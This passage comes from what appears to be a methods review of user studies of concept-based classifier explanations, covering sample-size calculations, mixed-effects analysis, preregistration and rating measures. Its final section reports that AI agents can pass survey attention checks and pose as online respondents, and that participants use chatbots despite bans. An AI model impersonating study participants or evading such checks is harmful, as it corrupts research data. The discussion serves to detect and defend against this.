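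Kenny and colleagues also present their method as a supplement to user testing, so the practical disagreement is about how much checking is enough. A safer use of language models is to debug the study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has them try out an experiment before people take it, so that researchers can revise the design. For a classifier study, a language model could point out ambiguous instructions, or show that the explanation gives away the label even when the class names are hidden.

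### Participants, items and design

A small pilot with people is still necessary. Warren and colleagues learned from theirs that participants were ignoring the AI altogether. Before their email study, Bogani and colleagues had 150 people classify emails without help, and used the results to choose a mix of easy and difficult ones. They also removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud but wasn't among the model's concepts. Participants could have used it to answer correctly while ignoring the explanation.

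Participants should resemble the intended users in what they know. Laypeople are suitable for testing a bird-identification app, but they can't show whether a radiologist would notice a false concept. If Chen, Feng and colleagues are right, participants also need to know something relevant to the task without already knowing the answer.

The items must include enough of the model's errors to measure how often people catch them. If an explanation raises the share of errors that people catch from 55% to 65%, a study in which each participant sees two errors needs about 205 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If each participant sees five errors, about 105 people per condition are enough. Both figures use the method and assumptions of the next section. However, frequent errors may make people trust the model less.

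The pool of items matters as well as the number each person sees. If everyone judges the same ten photographs, recruiting more people gives a more precise answer about those ten but no information about others. Bogani and colleagues drew each person's ten birds from a pool of 20, but the model had misclassified only four of the 20.

Each participant sees one condition in a between-person design and all of them in a within-person design. A within-person study needs fewer people because differences in skill largely cancel out, but participants carry over what they learn from one condition to the next. Somebody who has seen "striped chest" in a list of concepts will probably keep looking at chests when only the label is on the screen. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it, so a between-person design is usually safer for testing concepts.

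Feedback changes what the study measures, because participants who find out after each bird whether they were right can learn when to distrust the model, even without an explanation. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback, partly to limit such learning and partly because real users often can't check the answer straight away. Practice sessions need similar care. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which people played a game alone, then with concept-based explanations, then alone again. The improvement between the two solo rounds shows how well the explanations taught the game, but not how well they support a decision while on the screen.

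### How many people a study needs

In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, people were right 79% of the time with the label alone and 83% with concepts they could change. Suppose these are the true rates and a new study is to detect the difference. The number of independent answers it needs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-tailed test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. With 83% and 79%,

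n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1659) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,504

Ten answers from one person provide less information than ten answers from ten people, because someone who is good at the task tends to get all of them right. If m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9:

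1,504 × 1.9 / 10 ≈ 286 people per condition

The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess until a pilot provides an estimate. The study would need about 218 people per condition at a correlation of 0.05, and about 421 at 0.2. At 0.1, doubling the questions to 20 would only reduce the number from 286 to 218 per condition. A within-person design in which everyone judged ten birds in each condition would need only about 136 people in total, if the explanation helped everyone equally and nothing carried over from one condition to the other.

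Many studies in the field are much smaller. HIVE had 50 participants per study, Panousis and Marcos had 50 in all, and Baer and colleagues had about 50 per group. With 50 people per condition and the same assumptions, a study has roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the 4-point difference. It could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, such as 79% against 88%. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a small true effect reaches significance only when chance has inflated the estimate.

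Bogani and colleagues chose their sample size by simulation, generating artificial data many times and counting how often the planned analysis found the effect. The simulations gave 82% power with 85 people per condition. But they simulated an interaction, in which the benefit of AI support depends on the true class and on whether the model is right. For the simple comparison of 83% with 79%, the same sample size would give a power of only about a third.

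### Analysing the answers

The analysis also has to account for each person giving ten answers. If the researchers treated those answers as independent when their correlation is 0.1, about 15% of comparisons with no real difference would come out significant, instead of 5%.

Mixed-effects models are the usual solution. For right-or-wrong answers, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + condition + person + item

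Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The person term is positive for skilled participants and negative for weak ones, and the item term is positive for easy photographs and negative for difficult ones. With these differences accounted for, the condition term measures the effect of the display. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, the estimated odds of a correct answer without AI were 3.81 to 1, a 79% chance. Seeing the label multiplied the odds by 1.44, which raises the chance to about 85%. The plain averages were lower, at 76% and 81%, because they include the very hard emails, while the model's figures describe a typical person and a typical email.

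Bogani and colleagues used a statistical model that let accuracy vary between people and between items, but did not let the effect of a display vary in the same way. If an explanation helps a great deal on three photographs and not at all on the others, researchers using such a model can mistake this for a general benefit. Adding terms that let the effect vary between items guards against this mistake, but estimating them requires more items.

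Each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and if there are no real differences, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never changed a concept in the email study, the comparison between interactive concepts and the label alone would have had a p-value of about .04 on its own, but it was .257 after correction. The correction also raises the sample size needed, from 286 to about 441 people per condition in the bird example, which is a good reason to plan one main comparison instead of six.

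Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a test of concepts, the plan would name the main comparison, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. Readers can then distinguish predictions from patterns noticed afterwards. The plan should also state when recruitment stops. If researchers test for significance after each of five equal batches and stop at the first p-value below .05, they will find an effect about 14% of the time when none exists. Bogani and colleagues also recruited in batches, but between batches they checked only how many participants were eligible, which avoids this problem.

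### Analysis choices that can create a result

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but removing people afterwards can make them differ again. The main analysis should therefore include everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the explanation. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, for example, attention checks removed far more people from the group without AI, and the advantage of interactive concepts over the label became significant only after excluding people who never used the concepts. Attention checks would be fairer if people took them before seeing their condition's display, so that the display can't affect who passes.

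A one-tailed test halves the p-value when the result goes in the predicted direction. Furby and colleagues and Pach and colleagues both reported results that were significant only because they used one-tailed tests. Such a test can be legitimate if the researchers chose it in advance and would treat harm the same as no effect. Treating them the same is hard to defend for explanations, which have sometimes made people perform worse. If researchers choose the direction after seeing the data, the false-positive rate is 10% instead of the intended 5%.

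Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false positive, just as running many tests does. Even when a study has no overall effect, testing ten independent subgroups, such as novices or older people, has a 40% chance of producing at least one significant effect by luck. Such a finding is a reasonable hypothesis for the next study. For example, Ai and colleagues found an advantage of expert explanations among the 56 people who started well in their circuit experiment, and labelled it exploratory.

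### Ratings and behaviour

Ratings are easy to collect, and some papers report nothing else. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) built a CBM from an existing image model and had 39 volunteers evaluate its explanations. Each volunteer saw ten images with the prediction and the top concepts, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visible features, whether they described the image faithfully, and whether they had a clear causal relationship with the prediction. The new method's concepts scored higher overall than those a language model had written without access to the images.

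The first rating is useful because people can judge what is visible in an image. One explanation in the survey supported "foxglove" with the concept "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", and volunteers would be right to rate it low, since no photograph shows that. The second rating measures whether the concepts are true of the image, not whether they are faithful to the model. The third can measure only plausibility, since volunteers can't see whether bright feathers caused the output "lorikeet". Gong and colleagues also used only images that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether the concepts would help anyone notice an error.

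Several experiments have collected both ratings and behaviour, and the two often don't match. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Buçinca and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed on the same decision task.

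Trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. Bogani and colleagues averaged ratings of eight statements, such as "I am wary of the system", and reworded some of them so that a person who agrees with everything wouldn't get a high score. They acknowledge that the scale can't separate trust in the concepts from trust in the label, although a participant might reasonably trust only one of them, so they also looked at how often people rejected correct labels.

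Satisfaction ratings can still show whether people would be willing to use a display, which matters because an explanation that people switch off can't help them. Ratings of understanding can't replace a simulation test, as the study by Baer and colleagues showed.

### Data quality in online panels

Most large studies of explanations recruit participants online, where some of the answers may come from AI. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. A typical attention check hides an instruction in the text, and an agent will read it more reliably than a tired person. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reports that Sean Westwood built an artificial survey respondent and called such systems a potentially existential threat to online survey research.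 Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the case by conflating different risks. One of the people who wrote this reply works for Prolific, the recruitment platform that Bogani and colleagues used, and another formerly advised the company.

Agents can pass, but that doesn't show that many are taking part. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, flagged 11–16% of those from Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and created the detection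 tool it used, so independent figures would be welcome. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* also found large differences between seven platforms.

If 16% of participants ignore the display when answering, a true difference of 4 points shrinks to about 3.4 points, and the study needs roughly 40% more participants to detect it. HIVE and the prototype comparison by Davoodi and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, though years before these measurements.

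A participant who asks a chatbot for help is harder to detect than a bot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate had not risen detectably in over three years. Five per cent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may make the estimate too high, but many also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe, which may make it too low.

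The rate can be much higher for particular tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, although some of them may not have been using AI. Participants in classifier studies may also be tempted to use AI, because they could show a chatbot a photo of a difficult bird and ask for the species. People in the group without AI have the most reason to do this. If they do it more than the other groups, the study will underestimate the benefit of the classifier.

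Payment rules do little to discourage participants from using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions clearly banning AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the format of most classifier studies. Prolific's detector for language-model use covers only open-ended questions. Asking participants whether they used AI doesn't seem reliable either. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, between 11% and 14% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, while the histories showed that 68% of the 408 had done so. Some of that gap is expected, because the 408 had completed about 1,750 submissions each and so had many chances to use AI.

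Video checks are a promising way to screen out fully automated respondents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes an experiment by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Agents are improving quickly, so researchers should test such a check against current ones before relying on it. A video check also won't stop a real person from consulting a chatbot. Bogani and colleagues excluded people who left the browser tab more than three times, which may catch some chatbot users, but not those who use a phone. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies to identify the few workers responsible for most of the assistance. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate of assistance in their data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%.
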